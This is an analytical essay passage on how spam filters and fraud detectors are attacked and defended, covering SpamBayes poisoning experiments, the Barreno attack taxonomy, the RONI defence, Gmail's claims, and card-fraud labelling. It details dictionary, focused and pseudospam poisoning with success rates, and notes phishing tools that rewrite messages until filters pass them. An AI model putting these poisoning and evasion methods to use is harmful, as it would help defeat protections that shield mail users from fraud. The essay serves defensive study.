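The dictionary attack aims to make the filter useless for all mail. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't weaken the effect of the other words, so the ideal message contains every word the victim might receive. Nobody could send such a message, but Nelson simulated it and compared it with three practical word lists. Two came from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and the third was the dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. The attacker added 101 messages, about 1% of the total.

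| Contents of each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most common Usenet tokens | 37% |
| 25,000 most common Usenet tokens | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary, 98,568 words | 18% |

The shorter Usenet list did as much damage as a dictionary almost four times as long because it included the slang and misspellings that people use.

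The attack is larger than the figure of 1% suggests. When the attacker sent 204 messages, or 2%, the Aspell version contained seven times as many tokens as the entire original training set. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. Nelson argues that an attacker can get around this kind of defence by dividing the dictionary among more messages. If the limit were 5,000 tokens, a length that fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection exceeded, each copy of the Aspell dictionary would take 20 messages, and 101 copies would take 2,020. Sending that many messages would make the attack much more conspicuous but hardly less harmful, since in the worked example they would still raise the score of "escrow" to 0.87.

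The focused attack is meant to block one particular message. In Nelson's example, a company wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer, so it sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. When the attacker knew half of the tokens in the target message, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter label it spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. The attack can work without disrupting other mail, so the customer may not suspect anything.

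Neither attack has to get an advertisement past the filter. The dictionary attack benefits the spammer if users lose so much real mail that they turn the filter off or search their spam folders for missing messages, because they then see the advertisements. The unsure label does little to reduce the harm. If unsure messages go to a separate folder, the user has to search it, and if they stay in the inbox, spam stays there too.

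### Classifying attacks on a learning system

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues introduced a taxonomy of such attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed it further in *The security of machine learning* (2010). The taxonomy classifies an attack by its influence, the kind of security violation it causes and its specificity.

An attack's influence is causative if it changes the training data, as poisoning does, and exploratory if it does not, as in evasion. The attack violates integrity if it gets harmful items through, and availability if it makes the system block legitimate items or otherwise become unusable. Its specificity ranges from targeted, which concerns a single item, to indiscriminate, which concerns a broad class.

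| Influence | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Train the filter to accept a future spam campaign | Dictionary attack (indiscriminate) or focused attack (targeted) |
| Exploratory | Add innocent words to spam, or disguise suspicious ones | Put the victim's address on spam, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the inbox |

A spammer could attempt a causative integrity attack by rearranging the words of a sales pitch into a harmless message and sending that first. Barreno and colleagues give the example "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", whose words can also form a warning to shop carefully. A filter that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns to accept the warning, it may later accept the pitch.

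Nelson tested a related method called pseudospam, which combines the text of a legitimate message with the headers of a spam message. He assumed that some users would label such messages as legitimate or fail to correct a filter that did. When pseudospam labelled as legitimate made up 1% of the training data, the filter missed more than 80% of later spam with the same headers, up from about 10%. The attack did some harm even when users correctly labelled the pseudospam as spam. In the larger attacks of this kind, SpamBayes missed nearly 15% of ordinary spam.

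Graham-Cumming found a much less efficient way to get spam through. He sent 341,700 spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, to a filter that automatically retrained on its own classifications. These messages diluted the statistics for real spam words, and the share of spam caught fell from 99.80% to under 97%. The attack got 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, using almost 3,400 attack messages for each one. Deleting rarely seen words from the filter's records would defeat the attack.

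There is also a theoretical limit on how much poisoning a learner can withstand. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li about an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. In general, such an attacker can prevent a learner from reliably achieving an error rate of ε if:

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

An attacker who controls just under 1% of the training examples can prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error rate of 1%. Word-based filters had levelled off at an error rate of 0.1% by 2004, and for that rate one example in a thousand is enough. This is a worst-case result that assumes the attacker can also choose false labels, so a particular filter may withstand more. But in general, a very low error rate on clean mail does not guarantee a similar rate when even a tiny share of the training mail is hostile.

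### Screening the training mail

Nelson and colleagues' main defence is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each candidate message, the defender trains small filters with and without it, then compares their accuracy on a quiz set of messages with known labels. In the fuller tests of 2010, the defender did this with three pairs of training and quiz sets, each set containing 100 messages. The defender also measured how each of 50 ordinary messages affected accuracy, and rejected any candidate whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median for those 50.

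RONI rejected every dictionary message in these tests. The damage from each one was more than five standard deviations from the median, so the attacks were easy to recognise. When there was no attack, RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam that SpamBayes caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary messages confuse the filter. Training took roughly a hundred times as long, although Barreno and colleagues had not optimised the code.

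A more serious problem is that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because they look less like older spam and more like legitimate mail. Those are the examples the filter most needs to learn from. Barreno and colleagues mention this risk but do not measure it.

RONI was much less effective against the focused attack. The next table shows how often the filter still classified the target message as legitimate when attack messages made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000 messages.

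| Share of target's tokens the attacker knew | Delivered without RONI | Delivered with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

The quiz set consists of past messages, which may have little in common with the future message under attack. Even when the attacker knew every token, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages. A defender could add likely targets to the quiz set, but would have to guess which messages an attacker might want to suppress.

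Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher even when the old thresholds no longer separate the two. They trained the filter on half of the mail and used its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds. For each possible threshold t, they calculated:

g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

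The researchers set the lower threshold where g was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95, and also tried 0.10 and 0.90. With these thresholds, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam during the dictionary attacks, and labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training mail, the filter also labelled almost all spam unsure, so the user would have had to sort it by hand.

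Graham-Cumming describes a simpler defence that Stern, Mason and Shepherd had proposed. The filter would treat common words as neutral, because an attacker could easily guess them, and rely on words particular to the user. This should weaken a dictionary attack, but it discards the evidence that common words provide. It also offers little protection from a focused attacker, who knows some of the user's particular words.

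### Poisoning in working mail systems

For years there was little evidence that spammers used these attacks. Mason wrote in 2008 that he had not seen any in the four years since the work by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. Nelson reports that some of his colleagues received suspicious messages between 2006 and 2010. Several consisted of unrelated rare words with no sales pitch, and training on them would probably have taught a filter to treat those words as signs of spam. But nobody had observed such messages in the quantities needed to poison a large service such as Gmail or Hotmail, and some may have been failed attempts to evade filters.

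Dictionary attacks may have been rare because a spammer who gets someone to turn off a filter does all the work, while every other spammer benefits from the unprotected inbox too. A company that uses a focused attack to suppress a rival's bid keeps the benefit for itself. But successful focused attacks are much harder to notice, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that they are rare.

Large mail providers let users correct the filter's labels, which gives spammers another way to influence training. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In the taxonomy, these are causative integrity attacks, and they are more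 direct than the dictionary attack because the false label itself trains the filter to accept the spam.

Bursztein shows that spammers were trying to poison Gmail's filter, but he does not say how much its error rates changed. He recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for instance by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. Spammers can respond by spreading their reports over more accounts. He describes an active black market in accounts, which he attributes largely to limits on how much each account can do.

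His other two recommendations test the new classifier before it replaces the old one. The operator can run both on the same mail and look for large differences, although a large difference may reflect a real change in spam. The operator can also require the new classifier to correctly label a "golden dataset", a curated collection of known attacks and normal messages. This works like RONI's quiz set, but the operator tests each new model once instead of testing every training message, which takes far less computation. It has a similar weakness, since poisoning can pass the test if it affects only messages unlike those in the collection.

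People also use false reports against legitimate content, to hurt a competitor or take revenge. Bursztein's example from 2017 is a group of users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings in app stores to push down the news channel CNN's app. He advises operators never to penalise anyone based on user reports alone, and to check first whether the reports are authentic and agree with other signals. These checks take time, and a provider that gives suspicious reports less weight will also give less weight to some honest ones, so guarding against poisoning may make it slower to learn about new spam.

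## Spam filtering at the large mail providers

Spammers have tried repeatedly to poison Gmail's filter, yet Google claims to stop almost all of their mail. In *The History of Digital Spam*, Ferrara (2019) judged that detection at the largest providers was approaching perfection. Gmail is therefore the strongest support for Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's view that spam filters keep up with spammers.

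### What Google claims

On its product page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Google claims that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware from reaching users. It also claims to block nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. The percentage does not measure how much legitimate mail Gmail wrongly filters out, and Google does not explain how it counts the bad messages it misses.

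In October 2023, Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* gave the same percentage and reported that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* takes both figures to describe the same mail. If 15 billion messages are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million get through each day. At 99.99%, about 1.5 million would get through, and Google could make the same claim. Both estimates depend on Google knowing what it missed. A reader fooled by a scam may never report it, and the scam would then look like legitimate mail.

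Google's claim has referred to different quantities at different times. *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) reported Google's statement that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in the average inbox. If 900 of every 1,000 incoming messages are spam, a filter that catches 99.9% of them lets through 0.9 on average. Since the other 100 messages are legitimate, spam then makes up about 0.9% of the inbox. If only half of the incoming mail is spam, the spam share of the inbox is nearly the same as the share of spam the filter misses. According to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, Google put the spam share of Gmail's incoming mail at 50–70% in 2017, which would make the two measures differ by a factor of about two at most.

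By then Google was describing the share of bad messages it blocked, and in 2022, 2023 and 2024 it repeated the claim that this share was above 99.9%. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell would predict a catch rate that stays this high for years. But the claim only sets a minimum, so the number of missed messages could rise or fall tenfold without making it false.

The overall catch rate may also be a poor guide to how well a filter stops the most harmful mail. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) reports that Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day, less than 1% of 15 billion. Gmail could miss one phishing message in ten, or about 11 million a day, and still catch 99.9% of all bad mail if it missed little else. A single message can be very expensive. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites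 the FBI's 2023 figures for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier. Victims filed 21,489 complaints and lost $2.9 billion, an average of about $135,000 each.

Some vendors advertise a false-positive rate. Ferrara reports that Cisco claimed its mail security appliance caught over 99.9% of spam and wrongly flagged fewer than one legitimate message in a million. If spam is still 50–70% of Gmail's mail and Gmail blocks 15 billion spam messages a day, it also receives roughly 6 to 15 billion legitimate messages a day. Google's public claim is compatible with an error rate of one in a million, which would wrongly flag at most 15,000 legitimate messages a day, and with a rate of one in a thousand, which would wrongly flag at least 6 million.

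Ferrara suggests that providers keep their methods secret because a good filter is a competitive advantage, a published one would help spammers, and a nearly perfect one is valuable enough to protect. This secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

### Live mail and test collections

Researchers usually test filters on fixed collections of messages. Fawcett argued in 2003 that this leaves out much of the difficulty. The share of spam in live mail keeps changing, but each collection has a fixed share, which ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% in the research he discussed.

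Tests on a fixed collection can also ignore the order in which messages arrived. In the 2002 archive that Fawcett studied, for example, the words "nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged together in week 18. If a researcher splits such an archive at random, messages from the week 18 campaign end up in both the training and test sets, so the filter is tested on a campaign it has already trained on. A live filter has to classify the campaign's first message before it has trained on any others.

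Gmail's size helps here, because the first few hundred reports of a campaign can protect everyone else.

Bursztein identified four difficulties in training classifiers against abuse. The first is non-stationarity, his term for drift caused by attackers who keep changing their methods. He reported that 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on one day differed from those it blocked the day before. A Google security whitepaper gives 63% for malicious documents, but documents are only one type of attachment, so the lower figure does not show that attackers have slowed down. Most of the new attachments Bursztein described were variations on recent ones. A list of known files would miss them, but a classifier that generalises well and is retrained regularly can still recognise them.

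His second difficulty is the lack of ground truth. Attackers imitate ordinary users, and even a person may not be able to tell a fake review from a real one. Researchers can set up honeypots, which are decoy accounts or machines that only an attacker has reason to contact, but attacks on honeypots may not resemble attacks on real users.

The third difficulty Bursztein describes is that the categories are ambiguous. Many Gmail users mark a mailing list they signed up for as spam because they have lost interest in it. In 2015 Gmail began to offer easy ways to unsubscribe or block a sender, which gave users a more precise way to show that they no longer wanted the mail and made their spam reports more reliable as labels. Senders also dispute the boundary. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Kumaran (2022) responded to questions from retailers, nonprofits and political groups about how Gmail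 classified their mail.

The fourth difficulty, a lack of obvious features, affects mail less than other services. To detect fake views of a video, YouTube may have little more than a count that rises over time. An email has text, links and sometimes attachments, as well as a sender and a machine that sent it. This is one reason to expect machine learning to do better on spam than on many other kinds of abuse.

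### Evidence the spammer cannot easily rewrite

The wording of a message is the easiest thing for a spammer to change, and links and attachments are not much harder. Gmail therefore also uses evidence about the sender. Kumaran lists the sending machine's IP address, the sender's domain name, whether bulk senders have proved their identity, and feedback from users.

Mail servers can consult blacklists of the addresses of machines that have sent spam. A spammer can switch to another machine, often one that belongs to somebody else, but this is harder than changing a word in the message, and providers soon list the new address too. Blocking by address can be very crude. Fawcett reports that some internet providers briefly refused all mail from certain Asian countries during the surge of spam from unprotected Asian mail servers in 2002.

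Ferrara describes a milder method called greylisting. The server rejects the first message from an unfamiliar combination of sender, recipient and suspicious sending machine, but records the combination and accepts a second attempt. Greylisting worked because legitimate mail servers normally try again, while spammers rarely did. Spammers could have retried, but doing so was a nuisance when they were sending millions of messages.

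Authentication makes it much harder to send mail in another organisation's name. Gmail uses the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send the domain's mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against a key the owner publishes. DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail. To forge a bank's address, a spammer would then need access to the bank's servers or private key, unless the bank had set up the standards badly.

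Phishing is more effective when the message seems to come from someone the victim knows. Ferrara cites a 2006 experiment at Indiana University in which 16% of recipients gave up their login details when the phishing message came from an unknown sender, and 72% did so when it seemed to come from a friend. In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail addresses. Google says the number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75%.

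Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and correctly authenticate mail from it. Authentication still helps Gmail because it ties complaints to a domain the spammer cannot easily disown. A domain's good reputation takes time to earn because recipients have to want the mail, and one large spam campaign can ruin it.

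Attackers can avoid this work by breaking into an account that already has a good reputation. AegisAI, which sells email security, reported in *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026) that 72.6% of successful AI-written attacks had passed authentication, and attributed this to hijacked legitimate accounts. The company has an interest in finding that older defences fail, and the figure covers only the attacks it observed.

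Limits tied to volume affect the spammer's income more directly. Google announced in 2023 that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate the messages, let recipients unsubscribe with one click, and keep complaints low. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* gives the limit as a spam rate of 0.3%. At 5,000 messages, 15 complaints would reach that limit. A spammer could split a campaign among many domains to stay below 5,000 messages on each, but would have to acquire and maintain all of them.

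User reports are the hardest evidence for a spammer to control, because an unwanted message annoys people however well the spammer disguises its wording. Spammers can dilute these reports with false ones, as they tried to do in 2017 and 2018, but they cannot stop real recipients from complaining. Providers use the reports as labels for retraining. Gmail can also delay suspicious messages for a more thorough phishing check, which affected fewer than 0.05% of messages in 2017, according to ITPro.

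These layers make Gmail's record harder to interpret. Its claimed catch rate stayed above 99.9% while Google added a neural network in 2015, a separate phishing model in 2017, an authentication requirement in 2022, and both a large language model and the bulk-sender rules in 2024. This record fits Li's expectation that error rates will hold only while people keep redesigning the system. It also fits the view that routine retraining was the main reason the catch rate stayed high and that the redesigns brought small improvements. Google has not published the data needed to tell which is right, such as the error rate of an old design that it kept retraining on new mail.

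Google could also change the conditions spammers work under by setting rules for bulk senders, who accepted them because they needed to reach Gmail users. The moderator of Li's hobby forum can retrain a filter but cannot make the rest of the internet adopt authentication.

### Making spam unprofitable

A spammer needs enough deliveries and sales to cover the cost of a campaign. Suppose the spammer sends N messages at a cost of k each. If d is the share that the filter delivers, r the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, and m the profit on each sale before sending costs, then:

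profit = N × (d × r × m − k)

The campaign loses money once d falls below k / (r × m), even if the filter misses some spam. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts d from 1% to 0.1%, so the spammer needs ten times as many messages to make the same number of sales.

Because k is tiny, a filter has to catch a very large share of spam before this happens. Ferrara describes the cost of spam as infinitesimal compared with reaching the same number of people by traditional means. Kanich and colleagues measured the revenue in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in its spam to point to an imitation pharmacy they ran. Almost 350 million messages over 26 days led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700 in total. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.5 million messages and less than $8 of revenue per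 million, so the campaign could make money only if sending a million messages cost less than that.

A defender can also reduce m, the profit on each sale. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues made more than 100 purchases from sites advertised in spam, and traced the companies that registered the domains, hosted the sites, shipped the goods and took the payments. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software advertised in the spam they studied. A spammer can replace a domain quickly and cheaply, but a shop that takes cards needs a bank willing to accept it. If those banks closed the merchants' accounts, delivered messages would earn nothing until the merchants found other banks.

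This approach does not require classifying individual messages. It works against spammers who sell goods, but not against phishers who steal passwords, because they do not need merchant accounts. Closing the accounts could also push some spammers into other frauds. Similar displacement occurs with payment cards.

### Measured changes in spam and phishing

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, tracked how the content of spam changed. They collected about 128,000 messages from 1999 to 2006 and counted the words in each, which gave them more than 250,000 features. They compressed these into 20 combined features, then averaged each one by quarter from January 2001 to July 2003, separately for spam and legitimate mail.

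The values for spam moved almost steadily towards those for legitimate mail, which hardly changed. Colbaugh and colleagues show one feature in detail and report similar results for the other 19 and for other periods. They interpret the trend as spammers adapting to filters. Its direction supports this, since spammers gain by resembling legitimate senders. But the messages came from several public sources and one researcher's spam trap, and the averages alone cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of sources.

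If spam moves in a predictable direction, a defender can train for where it will be next. Colbaugh and colleagues represented each message i as a list of feature values xᵢ with a correct label yᵢ, and looked for filter weights w that would do well against the most damaging shift a:

min over w, max over a: Σ loss(yᵢ, w · (xᵢ + a)) − α‖a‖³ + β‖w‖³

The sum measures the filter's mistakes. The spammer chooses the shift *a* to increase them, but the α term penalises large shifts because a heavily altered message no longer sells anything. The β term discourages extreme weights, which tend to fit the training messages too closely. For simplicity, the formula shifts legitimate messages as well, although a spammer controls only the spam.

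They trained this predictive filter and a naive Bayes filter on the 1,000 oldest spam and 1,000 oldest legitimate messages, then tested both on the next four years of mail without retraining. Naive Bayes lost substantial accuracy, while the predictive filter lost almost none. This is encouraging for defenders, but the spammers in this data were adapting to the filters of their own time. They had no reason to look for a way around the predictive filter because they had never faced it.

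Colbaugh and colleagues also tested unpredictability as a defence. They built two classifiers, each from ten randomly chosen features, and switched between them at random. On ordinary mail the pair was 96.2% accurate, slightly below the 98.4% of a single classifier using all 20 features. Against the most damaging shift they could calculate, the single classifier's accuracy fell to 66.1% and the pair's to 86.8%.

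In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) took about 10,000 phishing and legitimate web addresses from each of four datasets spanning 2016 to 2024. They described each address by up to 75 features, such as its characters and whether it redirects the visitor. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on one year's data and tested it on data from later years. The table shows the percentage of phishing addresses it detected.

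| Training data | Tested on 2016 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3 | 56.2 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| 2019 | – | 83.1 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 2021 | – | – | 78.4 | 68.9 |

A classifier trained on 2016 data missed 14% of the phishing addresses from 2016 and 43% of those from 2024. When the training and test years are the same, the figures come from repeatedly holding back part of that year's data for testing. Newer training data helped in every later year, which supports frequent retraining. The 2016 classifier's partial recovery in 2021 is less impressive because the classifier also flagged 33.4% of legitimate addresses that year, up from 21.4% in 2019.

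The four datasets came from different repositories, so some of the loss may reflect how each repository gathered and labelled its addresses. Fernando and Komninos also tested three outside datasets, each covering one to three years, by training on the earlier addresses and testing on the later ones. The random forest still detected 93.9–96.5% of the phishing addresses. The shorter time spans and different features could explain some of the difference, but these results suggest that the losses in the table are larger than the change in phishing alone would cause.

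They also built a correction that compares each address with known phishing and legitimate examples and can overrule the classifier. It raised the 2016 classifier's detection rate to 74–75% in all three later years and lowered its false-positive rate. This recovered much of the loss without full retraining, but the correction needs its own examples, which must differ from the training data. The corrected system still missed about a quarter of phishing addresses, so it fell far short of the performance Gmail claims. A mail provider would combine the address with the sender's reputation, the text and user reports.

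### Language models on both sides

Rewording a message was already easy, and large language models make it easier. They also write fluently in many languages, so clumsy wording is no longer a dependable sign of a scam. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) reports a lawsuit in which Google accused a suspected Chinese cybercrime group of using Google's own model. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that criminals can buy software that tests messages against spam filters and automatically rewrites the ones that fail. Lowd and Meek's attack needed thousands of queries to find useful words, and this software automates the same kind of search over whole messages.

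There are few reliable figures on how much phishing is written by language models. AegisAI studied more than 20,000 malicious emails and estimated that AI-written spear phishing, which targets particular people, rose from 2.8% to 13.9% of the phishing it observed during 2025. It also found that AI-written messages got past traditional filters more than half the time and were 75% more successful than those written by people. If 50% of the AI-written messages got through, about 29% of the human-written ones did. Both rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% implied by Google's claim. Google counts all the mail sent to Gmail, most of it crude, while a security company may see mainly the attacks that are hard for its customers' other filters to catch.

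The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses above $893 million, according to WTOP's *AI is a gold mine for spammers and scammers* (2026). These complaints include scams outside email, and victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six neural-network spam filters on altered text. On a collection based on Enron's mail, a filter that reads words in sequence classified 98.6% of the unaltered messages correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.4%, little better than guessing, when the researchers replaced the most influential words with a marker the filter did not recognise. When they used synonyms instead, it fell only to 96.3%. A second filter, which detects short patterns of words, dropped from 98.9% to 77.1% in its worst test and to 97.1% with synonyms.

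The most damaging changes would also have ruined many of the messages for human readers, whom spammers still need to persuade. Replacing words with synonyms kept the messages more usable but did little harm to the filters, although some of the chosen words had no synonyms and were left unchanged. The attack selected words using the first filter's scores, which helps explain why that filter did worst. It is unclear which kind of error increased, because the paper defines false positives in the usual way, as legitimate mail marked as spam, but attributes their rise to spam passing as legitimate.

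Defenders have begun to build language models into their filters. *EvoMail* (2025) combines one with a network that links related evidence from different parts of a message, and keeps a memory of earlier attacks. The paper reports better accuracy than existing methods on four public collections and on artificially altered messages. All four collections are many years old, including Ling-Spam, the collection of linguists' mail that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004. For the reasons Fawcett gave in 2003, good results on them are weak evidence of how well the filter would handle mail that criminals write with current models.

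Google has more relevant data but publishes less about its results. Its *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model that the company trained on phishing, malware and spam. Google says that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This figure comes from live mail, so it is more useful than a test on an old collection. But it counts only the scams that people recognised, so reports could also have fallen because scams became more convincing.

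9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) adds that the model helps block 20% more spam. This is hard to reconcile with the older claim that Gmail stopped 99.9% of spam, because catching all the rest would have increased the number of blocked messages by only 0.1%. The 20% must therefore reflect a narrower category of spam, growth in the volume of spam, or messages that Google had not previously counted as spam.

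The model may help more with labeling mail than with catching spam directly. 9to5Google reports that the model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Google could before. Checking reports was one of the slow steps in learning about a new campaign, so faster checking lets Gmail retrain sooner and with cleaner labels, as long as recipients notice the spam and report it.

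## Payment card fraud

Cardholders may not notice a fraudulent payment until they check their statements, so a bank's fraud detector gets its labels much later than a spam filter does. Mail users can mark a message as spam seconds after reading it.

### From risk score to chargeback

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order a £400 phone from an online shop. The shop sends the card number, the amount and its own details through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank adds what it knows about the account, such as the cardholder's usual spending and the number of payments in the past hour. A classifier turns all this into a risk score in a fraction of a second, and the bank approves or refuses the payment. Computers record all these inputs automatically, so the first half of the task is very well defined.

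If the score is high but not high enough for a refusal, the bank may approve the payment and ask an investigator to contact the cardholder. Investigators have time for only a small share of payments, and for the rest the bank waits for complaints. The cardholder may find the charge weeks later and dispute it, and the bank can then reverse the payment in a chargeback. The loss may then fall on the shop, which has already handed over the goods, or on the shop's bank (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*). The cardholder's bank uses the dispute to label the payment as fraud. Honest payments get no such label, so the bank assumes that a payment was legitimate once enough time has passed without a complaint.

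Both "fraud" and "legitimate" labels contain errors. Some cardholders overlook small fraudulent charges, and others report their own purchases as fraud. Gerdes and colleagues warn that finding out what really happened is often too expensive.

A refused payment leaves even less evidence, because no money moves and nobody has anything to dispute. Gerdes and colleagues leave refused payments out of their fraud figures. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects data from British banks and card companies, also counts only cases that caused a loss. It reports separately that the industry prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, compared with losses of £594.9 million. The figure for prevented fraud has to rest on evidence other than chargebacks, such as what cardholders say when the bank contacts them.

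### Training on the payments that went through

Selective labels can mislead a bank when it retrains its model. Suppose 1,000 payments to one kind of merchant include 200 frauds. The bank refuses the 300 payments with the highest scores, of which 180 are fraudulent, and approves the other 700, which include the remaining 20 frauds. If it retrains only on approved payments, the fraud rate at these merchants appears to be 2.9% instead of 20%, and the new model may approve payments that the old one would have refused. If the bank instead records every refused payment as fraud, the rate appears to be 32%, because 120 legitimate payments are mislabeled, and the new model learns from those errors.

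A bank can obtain some of the missing labels by approving a random sample of the payments it would normally refuse. If it refuses 10,000 payments a month, approving 1% of them would provide 100 labelled examples. If 60 of these were fraudulent and each cost £158, the average loss per case of UK card fraud in 2025, the sample would cost about £9,500 a month. That may be a reasonable price for estimating how many honest customers the bank turns away, but 100 examples are too few to reveal much about any one kind of fraud.

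*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector designed around the delay in labelling payments. In its model of a bank, investigators check a small number of alerts each day and report back quickly, while labels for all other payments arrive later. The quick labels are the most up to date, but they are few and cover only payments that the current classifier flagged. If the bank combines all the labels into one training set, the far more numerous older labels outweigh the quick ones.

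They therefore trained one classifier on the investigators' feedback and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two estimates. On more than 75 million payments, the combined classifier found more fraud among the alerts that investigators had time to check than a single classifier trained on all the labels. The improvement came from using the same labels differently. But the payments were historical, so the fraudsters could not respond to the new detector.

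### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments. It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% are correct. Most alarms are false even though the detector is good at telling the two classes apart, because legitimate payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1.

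The Federal Reserve (2018) counted 11.7 fraudulent payments for every 10,000 US credit card payments in 2016, so one in a thousand is a realistic rate. The Paypers gives a much lower rate, 0.015%, for cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) in the first half of 2023. At that rate, the same detector would raise 135 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only slightly more than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Both official rates exclude fraudulent payments that banks refused, so a detector would encounter somewhat more fraud than they imply.

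In the first example, the bank would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.09% for half of its alerts to be correct while still catching 90% of fraud. It could also investigate only the payments with the highest scores. If its staff can check 1,000 of the 10,890 alerts and pick them at random, they will find about 83 frauds. They can find several times as many if the model ranks the alerts well, which is why Dal Pozzolo and colleagues judged their detector by the alerts at the top of the list.

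False alarms remain common, and they subject honest customers to refusals, delays or extra checks. PYMNTS's *Fraud Is Moving Beyond Transactions to Attack Identity* cites a 2026 survey by the software company FICO in which a third of organisations reported high or very high false-positive rates.

### A detector that learns each customer's habits

Comparing customers with their own past behaviour can reduce false alarms. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997), Fawcett and Foster Provost applied this idea to mobile phones. Thieves were copying the identifying numbers that phones transmitted and making calls on the owners' accounts. A long call at night might be suspicious on one account and routine on another, so a single limit for all accounts would work badly.

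Their system first searched past calls for rules that separated fraud from normal use, such as calls made at night from a particular area. It turned each rule into a monitor, which measured how often a customer normally made such calls and how far current use departed from that level. Finally, it trained a linear classifier to weight the monitors' outputs and raise an alarm on accounts with likely fraud.

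The phone company could repeat the whole process when fraud changed, producing new rules and monitors as well as new weights, so the system automated some of the redesign that Li expects people to keep doing. It performed better than hand-crafted methods in Fawcett and Provost's tests. But it could build monitors only from information already in the call records, so people still had to decide when the company needed to record something new.

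### What the chip stopped

The largest change in card fraud came from new hardware, the chip. The magnetic stripe on an old card holds fixed data, so anyone who reads it can copy it to a blank card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a different code for each payment, so a thief who records one payment cannot produce the code for the next. In the UK, the chip came with a PIN, which also made stolen cards harder to use in shops. Neither the chip nor the PIN protects an online payment in which the buyer only types in the card's details.

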